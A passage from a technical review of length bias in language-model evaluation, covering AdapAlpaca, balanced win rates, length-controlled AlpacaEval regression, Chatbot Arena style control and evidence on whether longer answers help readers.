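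They tested the split by changing one part at a time. Pasting GPT-4's answer three times in a row added length but no information, and the judge preferred the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily, even though their information mass was close to the original's. But asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for a concise one lowered it to 16.0%. For this judge, length seems to matter mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

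The theory is less rigorous than these results may suggest. Hu and colleagues assume that desirability and information add up, and entropy measures useful and irrelevant information alike. If they are right, however, matching answers on length also removes much of the difference in information, including useful information. AdapAlpaca would then mostly measure desirability.

Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to examine how much of DPO's improvement depends on length. They compared the open model Tülu 2 before and after DPO at three model sizes. DPO lengthened the average answer by about 80 words.

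| Model size | AlpacaEval, before → after DPO | AdapAlpaca, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

In percentage points, 68% to 84% of the improvement remains after matching for length. This probably overstates the share, because the matched references are easier for Tülu to beat, and when win rates are this low, the same improvement in quality adds more points to a higher starting rate. Converting the win rates to reward gaps with the Bradley-Terry formula corrects for this and leaves 53% to 67% of the improvement. On either scale, DPO did more than lengthen the answers, but a substantial part of its measured gain depended on length.

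AdapAlpaca's judge also agreed closely with people when answers were similar in length. Across three sets of GPT-4 answers, its win rates differed from those of 25 human participants by about 1 point, compared with 3 to 5 points on ordinary AlpacaEval. However, the judge and the participants could still share a bias.

The ranges are wide, so length can still matter within them. A 30-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. The references also change abruptly at each boundary. A 195-word answer is compared with a reference from a set that averages 146 words, and a 205-word answer with one from a set that averages 355. This affects the Tülu results, because DPO moved the 70B model's average across the first boundary, from 184 words to 267. The method also assumes that GPT-4 writes equally well at every length, a weakness Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Producing the references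 takes about 4,000 generations, and a new baseline model needs a new set.

Two simpler designs do not require extra written references. The evaluator can put a length limit in the instruction so that both models aim for the same length, as in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which argues that many requests leave the expected length unclear. But the score then depends partly on how well each model obeys limits, and it does not measure the answers users get when they set no limit.

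The other option is to cut the longer answer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends truncating both answers to the length of the shorter one plus 20% before judging, or telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length. In the kettle example, the 300-word answer would end after 180 words, perhaps in the middle of a step. Judges dislike unfinished answers, as Soumik found with pairs in which one answer broke off early. Truncation can therefore replace a bias for the longer answer with a bias against it. Truncation is safer when answers put the main point first.

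### Balanced win rates

A balanced win rate uses every pair of answers. The evaluator splits the prompts into those where the tested model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate for each group, and averages the two rates with equal weight.

Suppose a model gives the longer answer on 450 of 500 prompts and wins 65% of those comparisons, but wins only 35% of the 50 where its answer is shorter. Its raw win rate is 62%, but its balanced win rate, which weights the two groups equally, is 50%. Giving the 50 prompts as much weight as the other 450 raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.6. With only 10 prompts in the smaller group, the standard error would be about 7.6 points.

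The method also assumes that the judge's length preference has equal and opposite effects in the two groups. This fails if the longer answers average 200 words longer than the baseline's and the shorter ones average only 20 words shorter.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) uses balanced win rates because the training lengthened a model's replies in dialogue. After three rounds, the model beat its starting version in 66% of comparisons on requests for help and 77% on harmful requests. The uncorrected win rates in later rounds were higher. Against a different model that initially wrote longer answers, the uncorrected rates were at first lower than the balanced ones, so the correction can raise a win rate as well as lower it. The paper does not correct the win rates for summaries,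 where the model was told to be concise and length was part of the task.

Dubois and colleagues tested balanced win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Balancing raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.94 to 0.95. But it made the scores less sensitive to prompts that ask for concise or verbose answers, reducing the scores' relative variation from 26% to 15%.

The main weakness of the balanced win rate is that a few answers can dominate it. Suppose a developer keeps 20 winning answers, each slightly longer than the baseline's, and cuts the other 785 to a few characters. The raw win rate is about 2%, but the balanced win rate is 50%, the average of 100% for the longer answers and 0% for the shorter ones. When Dubois and colleagues tried a similar attack with GPT-4's answers, balancing added 40.8 points to a raw win rate of 3.7%. A regression adjustment was much harder to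 exploit and also did better on the other two measures. Balancing could also inflate a score unintentionally, for example if a model refuses most requests in one line and answers at length only when it does well. Reports of a balanced win rate should therefore include the size and win rate of both groups.

### Length budgets for raters

The controls so far take the judgements as given and adjust what goes into the comparison. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) instead changed the question they asked raters. If one summary had 100 tokens and another had 200, for example, they asked raters to imagine that the writers had budgets of 100 and 200 tokens, and to say which summary used its budget better.

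Wu and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so they saw no need to correct their results for it. Length had been a significant confounder in the earlier OpenAI project on Reddit summaries, which used many of the same raters. The difference suggests that the instruction worked, but this was not a controlled test, because the texts also changed from Reddit posts to books and nobody rated the same summaries without the instruction.

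A length budget can also improve the training data, which a correction at the end of a project cannot do. The reward model learns from the raters' answers, so it is less likely to favour long summaries if the raters ignore length. Wu and colleagues still capped summaries at 128 to 384 tokens, depending on the stage of the task.

This rule makes the judgement harder and changes what the label means. A perfect 20-word summary can beat a good 200-word one, even if most readers would prefer the longer summary. The policy then learns little from the labels about how long its answers should be. The method also depends on raters following an unnatural instruction. Wu and colleagues paid their raters by the hour, trained them extensively and often had a second person review their work, which an anonymous voting site cannot do.

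Current advice is to tell judge models to penalise unnecessary length. This is similar to the budget instruction and easy to try on any benchmark, but it can backfire. Some judges already slightly favour shorter answers, and the instruction could make that preference strong. Running the padded and truncated pairs from Soumik's test with and without the instruction would show whether it removes the bias or reverses it.

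## Estimating an equal-length win rate by regression

Regression can estimate a length-controlled win rate from pairs of answers that differ in length. The evaluator keeps every pair and needs no new answers or judgements, but has to assume a particular relationship between length and the verdict.

### The common method

A logistic regression predicts the verdict from two terms:

$$P(\text{tested model wins}) = \sigma(\theta + \phi\, d)$$

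Here *σ* is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and *d* measures how much longer the tested model's answer is than its rival's, with zero meaning equal length. The slope *φ* is the effect of length on the verdict, and *θ* is the tested model's advantage at equal length. Fitting the regression finds the values of *θ* and *φ* that make the observed verdicts most probable. Setting *d* to zero then gives the length-controlled win rate, *σ*(*θ*).

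The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), because the formula is a straight line on that scale. A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of about 1.

Suppose a trained model wins 70% of comparisons when its answer is twice as long as the reference model's, and 84.5% when it is four times as long. The log-odds are 0.85 and 1.70, so doubling the length adds 0.85. Subtracting 0.85 from the log-odds at twice the length gives 0 at equal length, or a win rate of 50%. By this estimate, the trained model has no advantage apart from length. But all of its answers in these comparisons were longer than the reference model's, so the estimate depends entirely on the same trend holding down to equal length.

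### Two adjustments for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to their human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each policy has its own strength *θ*, and the length term uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \phi \ln\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

People preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and about 65% after controlling for length. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that model and the supervised model of the same size.

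The study's design probably helped keep the correction small. The task was to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and the researchers kept only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens. Summary lengths could not differ much, so the regression did not have to predict far beyond the data.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the plain ratio of the lengths in characters instead of its logarithm. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the preference labels in place of people. For each pair of policies they fitted a separate regression to human verdicts and took its prediction at a ratio of 1:

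$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\left(\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B} - 1\right)\right)$$

| Comparison | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF against supervised, summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF against supervised, summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLAIF against RLHF, summaries | 50% | 47% |
| RLHF against supervised, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against supervised, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |

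Models from both kinds of training still beat the supervised model at equal length. Adjusting for length lowered RLHF's win rate from 73% to 61% on summaries, but only from 64% to 61% on dialogue. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy meaningfully improved on the supervised model after a length correction.

The correction can also raise a score. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately, so Lee and colleagues estimated what each policy's harmless rate would be at the supervised model's average length. RLHF's rate rose from 76% to 78%, and RLAIF's from 88% to 91%.

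### One adjustment by hand

The published averages for RLHF summaries are enough to estimate the size of the length effect. The RLHF summaries averaged 161 characters and the supervised ones 132.

1. In log-odds, the raw win rate of 73% is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.995, and the adjusted rate of 61% is ln(0.61/0.39) = 0.447.
2. The adjustment therefore removed 0.995 − 0.447 = 0.548.
3. The ratio of the average lengths is 161/132 = 1.22, which is 0.22 above equal length.
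4. Dividing 0.548 by 0.22 gives a slope of about 2.5 in log-odds per unit of ratio.

This slope is back-calculated from published figures; Lee and colleagues do not report it. The calculation assumes that every pair has the average ratio, and rounding in the published figures alone means the slope could be anywhere from 2.2 to 2.8. The same calculation for RLAIF summaries, which averaged 164 characters, gives about 2.2, so the two comparisons roughly agree.

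A slope of 2.5 is steep. Between two summaries with equally good content, one 10% longer would win 56% of the time, and one 22% longer 63%. For a summary three times as long, the formula predicts a win rate above 99%, which is hard to believe. The slope describes the narrow range of lengths in this data and should not be applied outside it.

The comparison of RLAIF with RLHF exposes a weakness of the plain ratio. The two policies' summaries differed by only 3 characters on average, so with a slope of 2.5 the correction should have lowered the win rate by about 1 point, but it lowered it by 3. Averaging ratios may explain the difference. Suppose policy A writes 100 characters against B's 200 on one post, and 200 against 100 on another. Their average lengths are equal, but the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. By this measure, each policy writes 25% more than the other. Log ratios avoid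 the problem, because in this example they are −0.69 and +0.69, which average zero.

The adjustments also varied between evaluations in the same paper. In a separate comparison, the win rate of an RLAIF policy trained with the same labelling prompt fell only from 67% to 63%, while that of the policy in the table fell from 71% to 59%, so the adjustment reversed their order. RLHF fell from 74% to 67% in another comparison, a drop of 7 points instead of 12. A single length-controlled win rate can evidently be off by several points.

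### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known version is the one that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval. Their regression predicts the probability that the judge model gives to a tested model *m* against a baseline *b* on an instruction *x*:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

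The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.

In the length term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. It gives 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three. The first few hundred extra characters therefore change the term much more than the next few hundred, which fits the idea that extra length has diminishing returns.

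The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder than others. For example, the baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks. Each instruction has a difficulty *γ*, and *ψ* measures how strongly a model's results depend on it. The term explains variation in the verdicts that is unrelated to length, which makes the other two estimates more precise.

The length-controlled win rate drops the length term and averages over the instructions:

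$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

This formula keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model scores exactly 50% against itself, because all three terms are then zero. If *m* beats *b* 60% of the time, *b* beats *m* 40% of the time, because swapping the models reverses the sign of every term and *σ*(−*z*) = 1 − *σ*(*z*). The plain length ratio lacks this symmetry, since a ratio of 2 is 1 above the equal-length value of 1, while its reverse, 0.5, is only 0.5 below it.

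A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard first estimates the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions. With these difficulties fixed, a separate regression for each model then estimates that model's other coefficients, including its length slope. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the existing scores.

#### The truncation attack

The truncation attack that inflates balanced win rates can also inflate a regression's estimate. If a developer cuts all but the best answers to a few characters, the short answers lose and the long ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

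The truncated GPT-4 answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then added weak regularisation, a penalty on large values of *φ*, so that the fit attributes poor results to length only when the model terms cannot explain them. This reduced the length-controlled rate for the truncated answers to 12.2%, with no perceptible effect on ordinary models.

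The attacked score is still more than three times the raw one, so the regularisation does not remove the error. But the attack would not have helped here, because the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates of 30% or more with their ordinary answers.

#### Sensitivity to verbosity prompts

A more realistic way to raise a score is to ask a model for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by telling each model to be as concise as possible while including the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent for four of the models.

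| Model | Concise, raw → controlled | Standard, raw → controlled | Verbose, raw → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

Length control nearly eliminated the effect of the concise and verbose prompts for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo. It did much less for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points between the concise and verbose prompts, compared with 15 before the adjustment. In log-odds, which account for the higher level of the adjusted scores, the effect shrank by about 40% for both models.

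Some of the remaining variation in the adjusted score is legitimate, because a request for detail can add useful content and a request for brevity can remove it. A good length control should preserve that variation. But a developer could still raise the score by several points by adding one sentence to the prompt, so a fair comparison requires the same prompt for both models.

#### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

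Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The *p*-value for the increase was 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

The ranking changed most for models whose answers were much longer or shorter than the baseline's 2,049 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model from Snorkel, which averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost 8 places. Proprietary models generally gained, while the largest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. This would make sense if some open developers had optimised for AlpacaEval and its judge's length bias.

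A higher correlation with Arena suggests that length bias had distorted the judge's ranking more than it distorts the Arena voters' ranking. It does not prove that the adjusted score measures quality independently of length, because Arena's voters also favour longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues also tested a simpler correction, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. It had a correlation of 0.96, and truncation added only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. They preferred the regression mainly because its result is still a win rate. Its fitted coefficients can also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would compare, even though the judge compared each model only with the baseline.

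### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena needed a different design because it has no fixed baseline or set of prompts. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced an adjustment for the site, which the LMSYS research group then ran. Arena's ordinary scores already come from a Bradley-Terry regression with one strength per model, so the group added style terms to it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \phi_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

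The features *f* are the counts of tokens and of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Before normalisation, this measure equals tanh(½ ln(*ℓ*<sub>A</sub>/*ℓ*<sub>B</sub>)), so it is a rescaled log ratio with the extremes flattened. The next table compares all four measures. The AlpacaEval column assumes a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and the Arena column leaves out the final normalisation.

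| Lengths of A and B | Log ratio | Plain ratio | AlpacaEval | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 500 and 1,000 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.99 | −0.33 |

AlpacaEval's measure gives a 20-token gap the same value at any length, while the other three depend on the relative difference in length. Which is better depends on how the raters behave. An evaluator can check by plotting the log-odds of winning against each measure and seeing which plot is closest to a straight line.

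Hu and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4 changed only the length of its answers, allows a rough check of the two length measures. Between 146 and 708 words, against reference answers averaging 364 words, the log-odds of winning rose by 1.3 to 1.5 per unit of log ratio, which is nearly linear. With the plain ratio, the slope was 2.2 for the shortest answers and about 1 for answers longer than the reference. Neither measure fits the longest answers. At 913 words, a log-ratio slope of 1.4 predicts a win rate of 78%, but the actual rate was 67%, lower than at 708 words.

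#### How much length mattered

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features, which gave these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | not included | not included | not included |

Between models of equal strength, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time, assuming the regression's units are standard deviations, as is usual after normalisation. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only 51% of the time. Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with the longer answers that contain them. Arena's voters therefore differ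 from the judge models in Soumik's test, most of which reacted more strongly to Markdown than to length.

Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th, and controlling for Markdown features as well moved it to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with the length control and to 10th with both. Formatting evidently mattered for Claude 3 Opus despite the small Markdown coefficients, which are averages over all votes and don't describe any one model's style.

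#### Later changes to the leaderboard

Arena has since made the adjustment part of its regular method. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, the style-controlled ranking was the default view of the text leaderboard on 28 October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

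Arena has also extended the method to the number of emojis in a response and its emotional tone. A language model classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Controlling for these features as well lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. Positive responses did well with voters even when the regression left out the formatting features.

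The same regression can also control for biases unrelated to style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two terms added in May 2026, when the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One term adjusts for people's tendency in these votes to favour the answer on the left. The other adjusts for the advantage a model had if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

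Developers can run the same kind of adjustment on their own data. LMArena released its ranking code as an open-source package, with an example of the style-controlled leaderboard. It also released 140,000 conversations with votes, token counts and Markdown counts (LMArena, 2025). The style coefficients were fairly stable from April to July 2025, the period these votes cover, so a correction fitted to one month's votes would probably have worked for the next.

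#### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, on which people compare two answers in the middle of their own conversations. In the unadjusted votes, an answer wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens longer. These figures add up to less than 100%, presumably because users can also call a tie.

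Scale's regression controls for differences in token count, Markdown elements and loading time, and for whether a model was already part of the conversation. After controlling for length alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first, and stayed there with all the controls.

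Unexpectedly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thinking. Controlling for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh.

That drop illustrates the risk of controlling for too much. Reasoning makes a model slower but can also improve its answers, and Scale found that it helped on harder prompts. The regression has no separate measure of quality, so controlling for loading time can remove some of that improvement along with any bias. Every added control carries this risk, including the one for length.

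### One slope for different prompts

A length slope is an average across prompts, so it may be wrong for any particular kind of prompt. Suppose voters reward length in explanations, with a slope of +1, and dislike it just as much in answers to factual questions, with a slope of −1. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, a regression on all votes would give a slope near zero, and the win rate would get almost no length correction.

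Now suppose a new model has average content but writes explanations that are one unit longer than its rivals'. It wins 73% of comparisons on explanations and 50% on factual questions, or about 62% overall. The regression would attribute this whole advantage to quality, although all of it comes from length.

In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on answers with web search differently from votes in ordinary chat, so it made the unadjusted ranking the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. AlpacaEval's instruction term lets some instructions be harder than others, but each model still has a single length slope for all 805 instructions, so the regression cannot account for a length effect that varies between them.

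With enough votes on each type of prompt, an evaluator can fit a separate slope for each type and compare the slopes. If they clearly differ, reporting a length-controlled win rate for each type makes more sense than averaging the rates.

### Answers that hardly overlap in length

Regression gives an estimate of the equal-length win rate even if the data contain no pairs of equal length. Comparing answers within length bands shows this gap because some bands are empty, but the regression estimate alone does not.

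The uncertainty grows with the distance between the data and equal length. For a given number of pairs, the standard error of the length-controlled estimate, in log-odds, is larger than that of the raw one by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\bar d}{s_d}\right)^2}$$

where *d̄* is the average length difference and *s*<sub>d</sub> is its standard deviation. With 805 verdicts and a win rate of 60%, the raw standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. If the tested model's answers are longer by one standard deviation on average, it rises to about 2.4 points. If they are longer by three, it rises to about 5.5 points. Training that lengthens every answer by a similar amount is the hardest case, because it makes *d̄* large and leaves *s*<sub>d</sub> small.

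AlpacaEval's formula also cannot reliably separate quality from length when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by at least two standard deviations. The tanh is then close to 1 for nearly every pair, so the data determine only the sum *θ* + *φ*. A raw win rate of 73% could reflect a large quality advantage (*θ* = 1, *φ* = 0) or none at all (*θ* = 0, *φ* = 1), and the length-controlled rate could be anywhere between 50% and 73%. The regularisation favours a small *φ*, which leaves most of the length effect in the score. This safeguard against truncation can therefore lead to too little correction after training that makes every answer longer.

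Figures from Stiennon and colleagues show how extrapolation can reverse a ranking. They compared a model trained on Reddit feedback with T5, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, by having people rate both models' news summaries from 1 to 7. They then estimated how much each model's rating increased per 100 extra characters.

| Model | Average length in characters | Average rating | Increase per 100 characters | Predicted at 175 characters | Predicted at 315 characters |
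|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit feedback model | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 5.25 | 6.47 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.50 | 5.92 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published slopes. T5 is slightly ahead at 175 characters, but the Reddit model leads by more than half a point at 315. The prediction at 175 characters is more credible because that length is only 1.5 standard deviations below T5's average. The Reddit model's lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 315 is nearly five standard deviations above its average, and nobody knows whether its summaries would have kept improving up to that length.

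The example also shows that when two models have different slopes, the equal-length win rate depends on which length is used. An evaluator then has to specify the length, and should choose one at which both models write some of their answers.

### Hidden causes of length and quality

Even with plenty of overlap, a regression cannot separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of other qualities that come with length. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question, which may make an answer both longer and better.

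Suppose a policy writes out its working on half of the prompts. Those answers are 50% longer than the reference model's and win 70% of comparisons, because the working catches mistakes. The other answers have the same length and quality as the reference model's and win 50%. Raters in this example do not care about length, so the true equal-length win rate is 60%. But the regression attributes the longer answers' extra wins to their length. It gives a length-controlled rate of 50%, the win rate of the equal-length answers, which wrongly implies that the policy is no better than the reference model.

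The regression can also underestimate the benefit of length and so correct too little. Hard questions tend to get long answers, and a model may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to length. Including a measure of difficulty, like AlpacaEval's instruction term, reduces this error because the regression then compares long and short answers to similarly difficult instructions.

Collecting more votes fixes neither problem, because it only makes a biased slope more precise. LMSYS and Scale AI both acknowledge that unmeasured factors could affect their estimates, and LMSYS planned randomised trials to address this. In such a trial, an evaluator would randomly assign each prompt a longer or shorter version of the same answer, keeping the facts and reasoning unchanged. The resulting slope would measure the effect of length itself. If it were much smaller than the slope from ordinary votes, the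 regression would be removing real quality along with the length bias.

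## When longer answers are better answers

The main objection to length control is that a fuller answer may help readers more. If it does, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement along with the bias.

### Two win rates for two decisions

Because length is a mediator, the raw and length-controlled win rates measure different things. The raw rate estimates which model people prefer as it is, while the length-controlled rate estimates which one they would prefer if both wrote equally long answers. Which rate matters depends on how the developer will use the model.

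Suppose a trained model beats its reference model in 62% of comparisons when answers are judged as written, and in 51% when they are judged at equal length. A housing charity wants to use one of the two models on its website to answer tenants' questions, with no length limit. Tenants will see the answers as the model writes them, so the charity should look at the 62%. A bus company wants to answer passengers by text message and will limit either model to 40 words. Passengers will never see the longer answers that raised the win rate to 62%, so the company should look at the 51%. The 51% is still only a guide, because it comes from answers much longer than 40 words.

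Both figures depend on what raters prefer, which may differ from what helps a reader. If the extra words help somewhat and raters also overvalue length, the share of answers that are actually better lies between 51% and 62%. If the extra words do harm but raters still reward them, that share could be below 51%.

### News summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested news summaries from ten sources and found that longer summaries received higher ratings for every source. The ten include the Reddit feedback model and T5, which were compared earlier on the same 1-to-7 scale.

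| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating | Increase per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 1.3B | 141 | 4.11 | 0.63 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3B | 138 | 4.26 | 0.68 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Reddit feedback, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
| Reddit feedback, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
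| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

The increase averages about 0.7 points for the six sources that wrote fewer than 200 characters and about 0.3 for the four that wrote 300 or more. This may be because the first additions to a very short summary matter most, though the figures vary a lot within each group. Each slope compares a source's longer summaries with its shorter ones, which cover different articles, rather than comparing a summary with a lengthened version of itself. The raters may also have had a length bias.

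Lead-3, the first three sentences of the article, was rated 6.23, while the reference summaries, which came from the "highlights" on news sites, were rated 5.54. At the references' average length of 314 characters, Lead-3's estimated rating falls to 5.68, which is still higher than theirs. On this estimate, length accounts for 0.55 of the 0.69-point difference, or about 80%.

The share of the gap that length accounts for depends on the slope used. The estimate of 5.68 uses lead-3's slope of 0.34. If the references were instead lengthened to 475 characters at their slope of 0.14, they would score about 5.77, and length would account for only a third of the gap.

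Stiennon and colleagues also read a sample of 143 comparisons to find out why the references lost. In 20 of them, lead-3 beat the reference by three points or more, and leaving these out would have raised the references' relative score by about half a point. Thirteen of the 20 references omitted a key point, often because the highlights were written for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information not in the article.

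When a summary leaves out key points, a longer one could have included them, so adjusting for length discounts useful content. Invented information is a fault at any length. The adjustment cannot separate these faults from a rater's preference for long summaries, but a person could do so by reading 20 summaries.

### Legal work with the lengths reversed

Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set through the prompt. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared. For a follow-up, the researchers deliberately changed the lengths. They had the same model write new versions of the weaker answers, aiming to make each one longer than the excellent answer by as many words as the old version had been shorter. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again.

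The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7% when the lengths were reversed. If the reversal changed only the sign of the length effect, the excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time with no length advantage, which is the average of the two rates. Its lead over 50% would then be 7.0 points, about a third of the original 20.3. The 95% interval for that fraction runs from 6% to 57%.

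A regression on the original votes could easily have missed this. The excellent or better answer won 64.0% of comparisons when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, so the size of the gap hardly mattered. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much longer it was. Since the better answer was nearly always the longer one, a regression would have attributed the fixed advantage of being longer to quality.

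The experiment shows that something about length influenced the lawyers' votes, but not whether they were wrong to let it. Yang and colleagues point out that longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting an answer to meet a word target can change its quality in other ways.

When lawyers scored answers one at a time against criteria written by legal experts, the intended better answer came out ahead only 54% of the time, compared with 67% in direct comparisons. The criteria may have left out subtle merits that lawyers recognise when they see two answers together, or the longer answers may have added little that the experts had thought worth listing.

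Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Language models graded the answers against the official scoring material. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but the models that generally wrote more did not earn higher scores overall. Longer answers apparently scored higher because a complete answer takes more words than an incomplete one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that graders given an answer key can reward completeness without rewarding length itself.

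### Longer explanations for confused students

More text can also hinder the reader. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between university students and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. They identified 1,718 moments when a student was still confused after an explanation, and examined how the length of the tutor's next reply related to the student's next message.

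Each extra 100 words in the reply was associated with 20% lower odds of observed understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Students showed understanding in 11.7% of cases overall, so a 20% drop in the odds is a fall of about two percentage points. After the shortest quarter of replies, 16.2% of students showed understanding, compared with 6.1% after the longest quarter.

These figures do not prove that long replies cause confusion, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. A student with a harder problem may get a longer explanation and also be less likely to understand it. The measure of understanding is also indirect, because it counts both students who said they understood and students who moved to a new topic without expressing further confusion, some of whom may have given up.

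At a given length, replies with an analogy, comparison or example had about twice the odds of observed understanding, though only 5% of replies contained one. A good example usually takes extra words, so a rule that penalised length regardless of content could discourage the most useful part of the explanation.

### How much text readers need

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the text of 500 model responses to mostly factual questions. The core answer made up about 42% of the text. Another 18% was irrelevant and 5% was conversational, such as offers of further help, and few readers would miss either.

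The disputed part is the 21% that gave additional helpful information and the 11.5% that explained the reasoning. Poddar and colleagues accept that users may like such extras, but compare them to business class, where the passenger pays more to arrive at the same time. They argue that models should give minimal answers by default because every additional token uses energy.

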